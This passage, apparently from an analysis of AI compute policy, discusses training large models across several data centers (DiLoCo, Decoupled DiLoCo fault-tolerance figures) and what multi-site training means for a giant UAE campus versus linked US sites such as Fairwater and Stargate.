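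Companies have already split training runs on a smaller scale. Epoch AI reports that Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Nvidia now includes multi-site training in its software because the largest runs need more power, cooling and space than one facility has. According to Lockwood, OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. Lockwood also quotes a Microsoft executive who described a network of up to 400 terabits per second between Microsoft's AI data centers. If one link could use all of that capacity, sites could exchange a full update for a 2-trillion-parameter model in less than a tenth of a second.

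Part of this problem arises even within one campus. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a network for clusters of more than 100,000 chips, which inevitably span several buildings. It keeps each copy of the model inside one building and uses the longer links to connect the copies, because delays between copies do less harm than delays within a copy. Academic tests are much smaller. *GeoPipe* (2025), for example, used 64 Huawei processors in three data centers.

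### Exchanging less often

Sites can also exchange data less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites merge the changes. If the sites in Epoch AI's example merged every 100 steps and spread the transfer over the whole interval, the bandwidth they need would fall from 6 petabits per second to about 2.4 terabits per second, which an undersea cable could carry.

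*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, goes further by letting groups of chips train without waiting for each other. A central program merges updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends the result back to every group. When a chip fails, only its group has to stop and reorganize.

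The researchers simulated chips that each fail once a year on average and measured how much of the cluster's time went into useful work:

| Independent groups | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

A group of 2.4 million chips does twice as much useful work when it is split into eight smaller groups. Splitting a very large run may therefore be worthwhile even where one site has enough power. The models trained this way performed about as well as those trained normally, but the experiments used thousands of real chips, not millions, so whether the quality holds up in the largest runs is still unproven.

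### What this does to the case for a giant campus

If the UAE dispersed its chips, training across multiple sites would recover much of the scale lost to a single run, raising the 2030 ceiling from 1,000 MW back to 2,300 MW. Each 400 MW site would have room for many whole copies of the model, so the chips that share a copy could stay on one site. That would address the concern of the adviser Andrea Zanon, who writes in The National that splitting clusters can reduce performance because large runs work best when chips sit close together. Linking the sites in a 1,000 km ring around the UAE would add only 5 milliseconds per exchange, and at Epoch AI's prices, fiber and switches for eleven sites would cost about $110 million. A strike on one site would stop only that site's share of the run.

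American developers gain more, because they have more sites to connect. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user of Fairwater in Wisconsin, a second Fairwater campus in Atlanta, and the Stargate sites in New Mexico and Abilene. Their combined capacity in 2028, counting only what Atlanta and Abilene have today, would be:

2,263 + 636 + 1,750 + 824 = 5,473 MW

That is more than the entire Abu Dhabi campus would have if completed. OpenAI couldn't use all of that capacity for one run, because it shares some of these sites with Microsoft and would need two landlords to cooperate on the network. But half would still exceed every foreign ceiling in the table.

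Linking sites also weakens the argument that US grids are too slow. A utility that can't supply 3 GW at one site may be able to supply 400 MW at each of several sites. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study that found that existing US grids could supply 76 GW of new data centers if those data centers reduced their power use for about 22 hours a year. Each site would still need its own grid connection and permits, and could face a local moratorium.

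Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get them. Long links between sites add points of failure and engineering work, and a future training method might need more communication than they can carry. xAI trained Grok 3 at one location, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), and developers have kept enlarging their biggest campuses since. A giant foreign campus would therefore still be convenient, but that convenience would have to outweigh the export rules, the security risks and the war, since the developer could connect two or three American sites instead.

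Abu Dhabi could also join an American training run. A cable route of about 14,000 km would add 70 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters if the sites merge their model updates every few minutes. With 710 MW in Abu Dhabi and 2,263 MW at Fairwater in Wisconsin, the run would be larger than either site could support alone, but Abu Dhabi would supply only about a quarter of the power.
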